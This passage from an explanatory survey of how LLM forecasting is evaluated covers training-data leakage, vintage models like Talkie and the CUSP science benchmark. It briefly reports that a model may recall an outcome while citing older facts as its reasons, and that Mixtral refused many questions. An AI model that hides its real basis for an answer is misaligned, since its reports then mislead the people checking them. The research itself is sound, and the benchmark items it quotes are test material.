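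The agents' records suggest that notes helped in two ways. Notes preserved evidence and feedback from questions that had already resolved, and they made forecasts steadier. When a search found only weak or old articles, an agent with notes often kept its earlier estimate, while one without notes started over and settled on a plausible story with little support.

Forecast-Dojo reports more mixed results. Ye and colleagues gave 12 models a notebook that carried over from one forecast date to the next, recording the current view, the evidence for it and any open questions. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24%, but forecasts improved for only six of the models.

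Differences between the two tests could explain this. A Forecast-Dojo agent works on one event at a time and can search the whole archive again at each date, so if it loses its notes, it can find the same information again with some effort. It also never learns how earlier questions turned out. A FutureSim agent handles hundreds of questions and sees its results as it goes, so it has more worth writing down. Memory may matter mainly when an agent has too much to research again, or when it gets feedback to learn from. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

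Forecast-Dojo also makes models easier to compare, because every model forecasts at the same preset dates. In FutureSim, deciding what to work on is deliberately part of the task, so one agent may have last checked a question yesterday and another a month ago. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent scored higher because of better judgement or better timing.

### Limits of the simulation

All 330 questions come from Al Jazeera articles. Roughly half cover international politics or war, nearly a quarter cover sport, and very few cover business or science. Goel and colleagues wrote the questions after the events, so the wording may contain hints about what happened, as Paleka and colleagues warned.

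They removed questions whose answers were available too early. One was about which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a measles meeting in April 2026. The organisation named Mexico in January, and a model with web access classified the answer as already clear from public evidence in November 2025.

They also dropped questions that models could answer confidently from material published by June 2025, and questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026. Dropping the first group makes the set harder than a random sample of news questions, so 25% is not a general measure of how often GPT 5.5 can predict the news. The corpus has gaps, notably social media posts, and Goel and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what the models could do with more sources and better tools. With 330 questions, each accuracy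 figure has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, although paired comparisons are more precise.

Nothing an agent does in FutureSim changes the next day's news. A real company that predicts a shortage, by contrast, might buy supplies early and make the shortage worse. Testing decisions like that would require simulating what would have happened if the agent had acted, and no archive of real articles contains that information.

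The models in the main results are now out of date, and few newer ones have results. GLM 5.2 did no better than GLM 5.1 in a later run. Claude Fable 5 was also tried, but its training data seems to overlap with the simulated period. The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same problem, since their knowledge cutoffs fall after 28 March, when the last question resolved. Testing these models fairly requires later questions and articles, which researchers can load into the same software.

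## Outcomes a model remembers from training

A frozen archive like FutureSim's or a search filter controls what a model reads during the test. But a model also answers from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. If the training text included the ONS release of 13 August 2026, a model forecasting as of 1 July could recall the UK growth figure of 0.4% without looking it up.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

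The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tried this on three models from 2024. They set four tasks, each with a stated cutoff:

- Stock prices: predict the share price of a large US company, such as Apple or Tesla, one year ahead. An answer within 3% of the real price counts as a leak.
- Event dates: give the exact date of a surprise event, such as a disaster, that happened a week, a month or a year after the cutoff. The correct date counts as a leak.
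- Wikipedia facts: list facts about a topic that people knew before the cutoff. A fact counts as a leak if it is in the latest version of the article but not in the version from the time.
- Research papers: name notable papers published before the cutoff. A paper that first appeared later counts as a leak.

For the first two tasks, Liu and colleagues also asked each question with no cutoff and kept only the ones the model could answer from memory. The table shows how the leakage rate, the percentage of answers that leak, changed when the prompt explicitly told the model not to use later information.

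| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 87% → 7% | 87% → 44% | 36% → 6% |
| Event dates, one week ahead | 67% → 38% | 60% → 27% | 97% → 98% |
| Wikipedia facts | 13% → 10% | 20% → 21% | 14% → 14% |
| Research papers | 82% → 86% | 66% → 81% | 78% → 77% |

The instruction worked best on stock prices, but it also raised the average difference between GPT-4o's predictions and human analysts' forecasts from $72 to $491. GPT-4o seems to have avoided the right answer without making a sensible forecast.

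Asking the models to check and redo their own answers worked better on event dates, where Claude's rate fell to 3% and Gemini's to 20%. On research papers, the rate was still between 39% and 81%.

One likely reason is that models don't store facts with reliable dates attached. Liu and colleagues suggest that models rely on which facts often appear together, and so confuse events that are close in time. GPT-4o leaked the dates of 67% of events a week after the cutoff, but only 12% of events a year after.

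These rates don't measure how much memory improves a forecasting score. The event-date questions reveal that the event happened, which a real forecasting question would not. The stock test counts a prediction that is 5% off as showing no memory, even if the model vaguely remembered that the shares had soared. The dates also need checking, because one published example asks when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground as if it were 28 January 2012, two weeks after the accident.

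### Separating memory from fresher knowledge

Researchers often look for remembered outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. If it does better on the earlier questions, they suspect leakage. But a model can also do better on those questions because its background information is more up to date for them. Its training data may include who leads each party and how the last election went, but not who won the next one.

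Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this second effect can look like leakage. They tested five models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. When all five answered questions from the same five months, the gaps nearly disappeared, with GPT-5.5's falling from 0.061 to 0.008.

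Zhang and Stadie's method uses a second model to separate the two effects:

1. For each question, subtract the model's knowledge cutoff from the resolution date. If this signed gap is negative, the outcome could be in the training data. If it is positive, it can't be.
2. Measure the question's difficulty by the crowd's forecast from before it resolved. Subtract the model's squared error from the crowd's to get the model's advantage.
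3. Calculate how much the average advantage falls between questions with negative gaps and those with positive gaps.
4. Repeat step 3 on the same questions with a control model whose own cutoff came before all of them. The control can't remember any of the outcomes, so its fall reflects ageing knowledge.
5. Subtract the control's fall from the first model's. The result is the inflation, an estimate of how much remembered outcomes improved the first model's Brier score.
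6. Add the inflation to the measured Brier score to get the adjusted score.

Suppose the model being tested has a cutoff of 31 December 2025 and the control has a cutoff of 30 June 2025. The Brier scores below are invented.

| | Resolved October to December 2025 | Resolved January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Control model | 0.17 | 0.21 |

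The tested model's advantage over the crowd falls by 0.05, from 0.04 to −0.01, and the control's advantage falls by 0.02, from −0.01 to −0.03. The estimated inflation is the difference between these drops, 0.03, so the adjusted score for the autumn questions is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The tested model's error rises by 0.07 between the two periods. Harder questions account for 0.02 of this, ageing knowledge for 0.02, and the loss of remembered outcomes for 0.03.

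Without the control, nobody could tell how far to trust the 0.12. Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's scores alone are compatible with any inflation from zero to the maximum possible, here 0.88, and that adding questions doesn't narrow the range.

The method assumes that both models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. A control that is too weak to benefit from fresh knowledge will hardly get worse over time, so the method will count the other model's decline as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, their inflation estimate for Qwen3.5-35B rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure was statistically significant.

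If there is no suitable control for the whole period, researchers can look for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff, because memory of outcomes should stop there while background knowledge should fade gradually. But the drop measures leakage only near the cutoff, so researchers can't use it to adjust a whole test's score without further assumptions.

### How much a vague memory helps

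Even a vague memory of the outcome can give a model an unfair advantage. Suppose that, without that memory, it would forecast a 70% chance that UK growth will exceed 0.6%. The question resolved No, so this forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49, where 0 is perfect. If a vague memory of disappointing growth moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 35%, the score falls to about 0.12, three quarters of the way to a perfect score.

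If a model's forecast without memory of the outcome would have a Brier score of *b*, and memory moves that forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the score falls by *b* × *w*(2 − *w*). Memory therefore helps most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. If the model would have forecast 10% for an event that did not happen, memory can lower its score by at most 0.01.

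Zhang and Stadie tested the formula and their method by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same general text, plus news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. The number of documents per question ranged from none to 64.

The Brier score of the copy that saw the outcomes did not improve on questions with no documents, but it improved by about 0.01 with one document and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, it improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions but only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula fitted most groups of questions but overestimated the improvement on the hardest ones.

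The copy trained without the outcomes beat the original model by 0.036, which confirms that background knowledge alone improves forecasts. This copy showed no significant jump at the artificial cutoff. The copy trained on them had a jump of 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so this copy learned to lean towards No in general. That made its forecasts worse after the cutoff and exaggerated the jump.

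The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Zhang and Stadie compared DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with models from other developers and found no significant jump at any of the four models' training cutoffs. However, the test could not reliably detect jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, and the planted leaks show that a smaller effect can still matter.

GPT-5.5's advantage over two earlier OpenAI models, which had made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff, and similar tests found sudden changes of up to 0.048 at dates where there should have been none. The drop is still good evidence of some leakage in GPT-5.5, but it doesn't give an adjusted score for the whole test.

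### Forecasts get worse as training data ages

The effect of ageing knowledge is easier to see over several years. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates questions from each day's news, in *Are LLMs Prescient?* They tested models on 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-option multiple-choice questions.

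Part of this fall in accuracy occurs because later questions are about events the models can't remember from training. But accuracy kept falling after their knowledge cutoffs, when every question required a real forecast. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, got 67% of the multiple-choice questions right for 2022, 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024.

Dai and colleagues gave models up to five relevant articles published before the day each question resolved. This helped, but accuracy still fell over time. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own cutoff than with none. Models could get around 90% right when given the article that contained the answer, but most still did worse on more recent questions.

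Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of the world was out of date, so they had trouble interpreting new information. That is plausible, but the later questions may also have been harder. Dai and colleagues switched question-writing models in late 2024, and Daily Oracle has no crowd forecasts that could be used to measure difficulty. Refusals, which count as wrong answers, also lowered some scores. When given no articles, Mixtral 8x7B refused to answer between 14% and 28% of questions.

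Recent knowledge is a fair advantage if it predates the forecast date, but it complicates comparisons between models. Claude Opus 5.5's later cutoff may be one reason it beat the GPT-6 models without tools in FABench.

### Finding leaked claims in a model's reasoning

Zhang and Stadie's method estimates leakage across a whole test. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) looks for leakage in a single forecast by examining the reasons the model gives for it. A language model splits those reasons into separate factual claims and gives the earliest date when each was public. The method treats timeless facts as safe and any claim that states the outcome as a leak. For most other claims, the software checks the date and searches for published sources if it is doubtful.

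Each claim then gets a weight for its influence on the forecast, called a Shapley value. The software reruns the forecast with different subsets of the claims and averages how much the result changes when it adds each one. Suppose a model explains its forecast for UK growth with two claims:

- Output fell in April, which was public on 12 June.
- The ONS reported second-quarter growth of 0.4%, which became public on 13 August.

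Suppose the model forecasts a 50% chance of growth above 0.6% with neither claim, 40% with only the first, 10% with only the second and 5% with both. Adding the first claim lowers the forecast by 10 points if it is added before the second and by 5 if it is added after it, an average of 7.5. Adding the second claim lowers the forecast by 40 or 35 points, an average of 37.5. The second claim is the leaked one and accounts for 37.5 of the 45 points, so the leakage score is 83%.

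One real question was whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a forecast date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims. Three described a settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August but which actually came on 29 September. A fourth gave the size of the fine. The leakage score was 46%. A model that misdates an event in this way can use information from after the forecast date while appearing to respect the date limit.

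Zhang and colleagues' remedy, TimeSPEC, tries to remove such claims before the model makes its final forecast:

1. The model searches the web with a date limit and writes a draft forecast with reasons.
2. A supervising model dates the claims and rejects any that are too late.
3. If it rejects any, the forecasting model runs new searches and writes another draft.
4. The supervisor checks the new claims.
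5. The model makes a final forecast using only the question and the claims that passed.

They tested it on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasts. Of these, 1,942 were Autocast questions that had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff. The table gives the leakage score and then the Brier score on those questions.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date limit in the prompt | 5.2%, 0.195 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 1.0%, 0.161 |
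| Date limit and claim checks | 1.6%, 0.201 | 1.7%, 0.132 | 0.8%, 0.160 |
| Date limit and search | 13.1%, 0.146 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 4.7%, 0.158 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8%, 0.161 | 1.0%, 0.126 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed most of the leaked claims that search introduced and kept much of the improvement in Qwen's and Kimi's forecasts. The other 827 questions resolved after every model's cutoff, so any real leak could only come from search. The leakage score on these questions was at most 0.6% without search, 16.7% to 18.5% with search, and 2.7% to 4.2% with TimeSPEC.

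The models may have remembered outcomes despite the low scores without search, because the method checks only the reasons a model writes down. A model could remember an outcome but justify its forecast with older facts. The influence weights can miss this too, because the forecast with no claims may already reflect that memory. TimeSPEC's last step also relies on telling the model to use only the approved claims, and similar instructions often failed in Liu and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked information without removing it from the model's weights.

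In one example, Qwen was asked to rank five healthcare shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before anyone knew about COVID-19. TimeSPEC ranked Moderna first, citing the company's recovery in 2019, and its explanation contained no leaked claims. Moderna did come first, thanks to its vaccine. The leakage score doesn't show whether the model predicted this from what was known at the time or remembered the outcome and used earlier evidence to justify it.

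A loss of accuracy does not always mean that a leak has been removed. In a forecast dated a week before the basketball player Kevin Durant signed his next contract, TimeSPEC predicted a salary of $29.5 million a year. The real figure was $41.06 million, and the other methods came within 0.2% of it. Zhang and colleagues call TimeSPEC's result an honest error. But they also accepted that a claim putting the maximum salary for a player with his experience at about $39.9 million was public at the time. A forecaster who used that figure could have come much closer without any leak.

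### Testing only on events after the cutoff

*Hindcast* avoids remembered outcomes by testing nine small and medium-sized models that predate its test period. Ye and colleagues take the questions from Polymarket and pair them with a frozen archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Whenever a model searches the archive or opens a thread, the software returns only items timestamped before the forecast date.

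The weakness is in how Ye and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets. For each one, Qwen3-32B searched the archive and rated how strongly the posts supported the correct answer. They kept only markets with strong support, then balanced the outcomes and varied the topics, which left 216.

They argue that a market can't test a model's use of the archive unless Reddit discussed the event. That would justify choosing markets with plenty of discussion, but not choosing them by whether the discussion pointed to the right answer. Someone forecasting at the time couldn't have known which markets those were, so the selection probably exaggerates how much search helps. Qwen3-32B, which did the judging, also had the largest percentage improvement of the nine models, cutting its Brier score by 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. It may have been the best at using the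 archive, but the same posts may also have influenced both its judgments and its forecasts.

Even on these favourable questions, search sometimes made forecasts worse. Many of the entertainment markets were about whether a particular song would top the US chart, and nearly all resolved No. Models usually guessed No without search, but when they could search, they found fans' excitement about a new release and treated it as evidence for Yes. Across eight models, search changed 31 more entertainment answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

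### How far to trust stated cutoffs

Choosing questions from after a model's cutoff works only if the cutoff date is right. Developers often give approximate dates and sometimes give none. Qwen3.5-35B's documentation gives only a year, 2026, and Dai and colleagues listed the cutoffs of three of their eight models as unknown. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) used "best-effort estimates" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because Anthropic doesn't always publish an exact date. To allow for errors in these estimates, it left a gap between its "before" and "after" groups by excluding markets that resolved in the first half of 2025.

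Even an accurate cutoff date doesn't exactly separate the events a model has seen in training from those it hasn't. Websites and data collectors take time to catch up with events, so training data often contains little about the last few weeks before the cutoff. The published date describes the main stage of training, and developers may use newer text in later stages. Zhang and Stadie assume that the stated dates cover all training. They note that the five models' early advantages nearly disappeared on a shared set of recent questions, which would be unlikely if one model had learned many of the outcomes during training. But the margins of error were around 0.05, so this check could have missed a smaller leak.

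For a model with downloadable weights, the release date is a safer limit, because a saved copy can't learn anything new. Zhang and Stadie used Qwen3.5-35B's release on 24 February 2026 this way in one of their checks. Using the release date shortens the test period, since it excludes usable questions that resolved between the real cutoff and the release.

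## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

A developer's stated knowledge cutoff can be vague or wrong, but researchers who train their own model can set the cutoff by leaving out all later text. If no later text gets into the training data, any event after the cutoff can be used to test the model's forecasts fairly. An early cutoff also allows much longer forecasts, since a model trained only on text from before 1931 can be tested on almost a century of history.

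Talkie is one of the largest models of this kind. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released it in April 2026 and described it in *Introducing talkie*. They call it a "vintage" language model, a term they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

### Building Talkie

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright on later works had not yet expired.

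All of this text had to come from paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary scanned text performed 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it tends to insert modern facts.

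To keep out later documents, the researchers built a classifier that looks for short runs of words that don't belong in the period, and used it to filter the collection. They then had to teach the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Ordinary training examples for this would have brought in modern knowledge, so they made their own:

1. They turned etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old books into pairs of requests and responses, and trained Talkie on them.
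2. They gave Talkie new tasks, such as summarising a document, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of its responses to train it further. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and computing power on recent web pages. The twin did better on knowledge questions, but Talkie did about as well on basic language and number tasks. Leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The twin helps show how training on old text affects a model's general ability, but it can't be compared with Talkie as a forecaster because its training text covers the events to be predicted.

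### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues tested Talkie's forecasting by measuring how surprising the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, taken from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", was to the model. They did not ask it for probabilities of future events.

A language model gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities gives *P*, the probability of the whole description. If the description is *n* bytes long (in English, about one byte per letter or space), then:

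surprise = −log₂(*P*) / *n*

Surprise is measured in bits per byte. Each extra bit in the total means that the model assigned the text half the probability. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a total surprise of 120 bits, or 1.2 bits per byte.

Talkie's average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise and introduces TypewriterLM, a smaller model with a 1913 cutoff. On 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines, Talkie's surprise averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for those after it.

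This is good evidence that most later events were new to Talkie, but weak evidence about its ability to forecast. A description of a 1960s event may surprise the model because it mentions television or a country that didn't exist in 1930, even if the model would have found the event itself plausible. The levelling off could mean that events 40 and 80 years ahead are equally hard to foresee, or only that their descriptions are equally unfamiliar.

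Luo and colleagues' figures for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, also suggest that surprise mostly reflects whether a model has read about an event. Llama's surprise was 42% higher for events after its 2023 cutoff, close to Talkie's 41% rise, even though those events came at most about two years after the cutoff, compared with up to 95 years for Talkie. The comparison is rough because only 38 events fell after Llama's cutoff.

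Getting a forecast from a model's surprise at the true sentence also requires comparing it with alternatives. Suppose a model assigns a total surprise of 40 bits to "Italy wins the 1934 World Cup" and 38 bits to the same sentence with Uruguay, the 1930 champions. The two-bit difference means the model gives the Uruguay sentence four times the probability. If these were the only possible winners, the model's forecast for Italy would be 20%. Italy won, so the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.64. The comparison could still mislead if the model favours Uruguay only because its victory appears more often in the training text.

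Talkie's conversational answers are easier to recognise as forecasts. When asked about a second world war, it replied that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. But it warned of possible conflict between China and Japan, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. One conversation isn't enough to show how often such warnings would be right.

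A clean cutoff keeps out later information but doesn't make a model reason as someone in December 1930 would have. When asked about 2026, Talkie predicted steamships that would connect London and New York in ten days. Ocean liners were already much faster than that in 1930, so the model seems to have drawn on older books. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, notes that training only on text from before a date doesn't guarantee that a model can tell the periods within that text apart. Talkie was only modestly good at imitating the style of a particular decade.

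### Writing programs without having seen a computer

An early cutoff also lets researchers test whether a model can learn something that didn't exist when its training text was written. Levine and colleagues tested models of several sizes, all trained on text from before 1931, on a standard set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at each problem and was counted as solving it if at least one was correct.

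The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, though larger vintage models did slightly better. Every correct solution was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best-known case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by copying the encoder and changing a plus sign to a minus.

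Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but 100 attempts give a model many chances to make the right one-character change by luck. A stronger test would check whether the model makes that change more often than equally small wrong ones.

### How later knowledge got in

Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he had signed. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt, put his term at 1933 to 1937, and listed the National Recovery Act, the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a good forecaster might have guessed his name, but not the names of his laws. The model also dated two of the 1933 laws to 1935, perhaps because its training data contained only scattered references to them.

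Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. Whichever is correct, they found that the larger model knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Wrong dates are one cause of such leaks. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to long-running publications that a library catalogue had dated by their first volume. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789. An old book can also contain newer text, such as a preface or footnotes from a later edition. A filter that evaluates each document as a whole may miss a few modern pages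 in an old book.

Modern models can also pass on later knowledge and habits during tuning. After tuning in which Claude rated its answers, the 7-billion-parameter Talkie started answering in the list format common on modern websites. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking TypewriterLM's training responses from old documents. Each response could use only words from its source passage and a short list of common function words. A modern model still wrote some of the questions, and people then checked those for later knowledge.

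Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain and date events. Talkie's conversational version gave the correct year and some other correct detail for 34.5% of 719 events before its cutoff, but for none of 1,025 later ones. Without the year requirement, it showed some knowledge of about nine (0.9%) of the later events. In an earlier run it correctly dated the New Deal to 1933, so results vary between runs.

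More later text may have got into the training data than these low rates suggest. Talkie failed to recall most of the events it should have known about, so it could easily fail to recall a leaked one. A vague memory could still improve a forecast, as Zhang and Stadie showed with newer models. Talkie's average surprise can't rule out leaks either, because a few leaked events would hardly change an average over thousands.

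### Less text and weaker models

The main drawback of an early cutoff is that it leaves much less text to learn from. Luo and colleagues compared models on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
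|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 32.3% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 49.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 48.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 65.9% | 51.6% |

On HellaSwag, Talkie only matches GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with an eighth as many parameters. Modern wording puts some models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday HellaSwag scenes in the style of the 1800s, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But Talkie's score barely changed, so unfamiliar wording probably explains little of its weakness.

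A bad forecast from Talkie is therefore hard to interpret. The event may have been unforeseeable from what people knew in 1930, or the model may have been too weak to use what it had read. Larger models would help separate these explanations. In April, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, by the summer. They also estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model as capable as the first version of ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Varnum et al., 2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter Talkie among the largest models of its kind.

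### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which an AI system trained only on what people knew by 1911 would try to derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "If that is possible, that would be AGI [artificial general intelligence]," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach in *The Einstein Test*, where one example uses special relativity and knowledge from before 1905.

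The cutoff year determines how much of the discovery the model has to make. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, but he had not yet described gravity as the curvature of space and time or found the equations for it. Language matters too, because Einstein published this work in German and the vintage models above learned mainly or entirely from English.

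Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the closest attempts so far. He trained *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers from before 1905. The text covers Max Planck's early work on quantum theory but not special relativity.

Hla's physics experiments, called Machina Mirabilis, used a related model, GPT-1900. He gave the model descriptions of observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal only if its frequency is high enough. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration.

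*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes one answer in which the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. According to the article, most attempts failed, and the model usually imitated the language of old physics without working out how the facts fitted together.

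Even the best answers are weak evidence of discovery, because Hla chose the puzzling observations and the lift experiment supplied one of Einstein's central ideas. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla also trained a version of GPT-1900 to reason about such contradictions. If the training rewarded answers that resembled modern physics, the model could have learned some of the solution from it.

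The cutoff wasn't strict, either. In his notes on *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla acknowledges that the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and he made the D34 version to exclude it. The physics training for another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, included texts from up to 1905. Planck introduced energy quanta in 1900, so those texts could have described them.

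The failures don't reveal much about stronger models, since GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the school science questions. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that size is not the main problem. He contends that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by looking for patterns, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing the starting assumptions, though they might derive the consequences.

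More recent results make that claim harder to defend. Zhang Jiaxin points out that in May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. However, the AI was working on a problem Erdős had already stated, while Einstein had to decide what needed explaining.

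Researchers can use invented worlds to test whether AI can make discoveries, without having to remove a century of text from its training data. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws. Mullainathan and colleagues tried something similar in July with simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Their model produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system. A shortage of old books can't explain this failure, though it could explain GPT-1900's.

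### A new model for each year

Finance researchers use the same approach with much later cutoffs. To test a trading strategy on news from 2008, they need a model that wasn't trained on text revealing which banks survived. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is one of several projects that have trained a series of models with cutoffs a year apart. According to Luo and colleagues, the cutoffs in these projects range from 2000 to 2024, with about 100 billion tokens of text per year.

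A series of models with successive yearly cutoffs lets researchers forecast each period with a model whose training data ends just before it. They can also give the models the same questions to see how much an extra year of knowledge helps. Talkie has only one cutoff, so its forecasts for the 1960s depend on knowledge that is at least 29 years old.

Recent text also needs less transcription from paper, and it better matches the conditions in which people would use a forecaster now. But researchers must train a separate model for every cutoff, which limits the size of each. The largest model that Luo and colleagues list has 4 billion parameters, less than a third of Talkie's 13 billion.

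## CUSP: forecasting scientific advances

CUSP, a benchmark released in May 2026, tests whether models that are good at science can also predict what scientists will achieve next. It has 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Of the six models tested, the best could usually pick the method behind an advance, but none could reliably tell whether the advance would happen.

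### From a paper to its questions

About three quarters of the advances come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Most of the rest come from popular AI papers, and 59 are scores on AI leaderboards. A language model split each paper's abstract into the problem, the method and the measured result, leaving out any names coined in the paper because these could give the answer away. GPT-4o then wrote the questions. Grok-3, from a different developer, checked them against the abstracts and rejected about a quarter of the 23,771 drafts.

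One example is a study of opioid receptors. Opioids relieve pain by activating a receptor on nerve cells, which passes on the signal through proteins that bind a small molecule called GTP. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover a New Way Opioids Can Relieve Pain*, *Nature* published the study on 17 December 2025 as "GTP release-selective agonists prolong opioid analgesic efficacy". The title means that compounds that favour the release of GTP can make an opioid's pain relief last longer. The University of South Florida, which announced the work, hopes it will lead to opioids without potentially deadly side effects.

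With simplified, invented wording, CUSP's four kinds of question about this study would look like this:

1. **Whether (6,411 questions).** Will a method prolong opioid pain relief by December 2025? The answer is Yes. An altered version adds something the study didn't report, such as "at half the usual dose", and its answer is No.
2. **By which method (4,128).** The model picks from four short descriptions. The right one is a compound that favours GTP release. A wrong one might be a compound that slows the breakdown of the drug.
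3. **By what design (4,135).** The model gets only the problem, and must propose a method and a plan for carrying it out.
4. **When (2,755).** The model names a month. The right answer is December 2025.

All six models have stated knowledge cutoffs before December 2025, so predicting this study's result would be a real forecast for each of them. But about 71% of the yes-or-no questions in the full set are about advances from before GPT-5.4's cutoff, so they aren't real forecasts for that model.

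### Results for six models

The table covers only advances published after each model's cutoff.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Whether | Which method | Design (out of 10) | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.04 | 0.270 |
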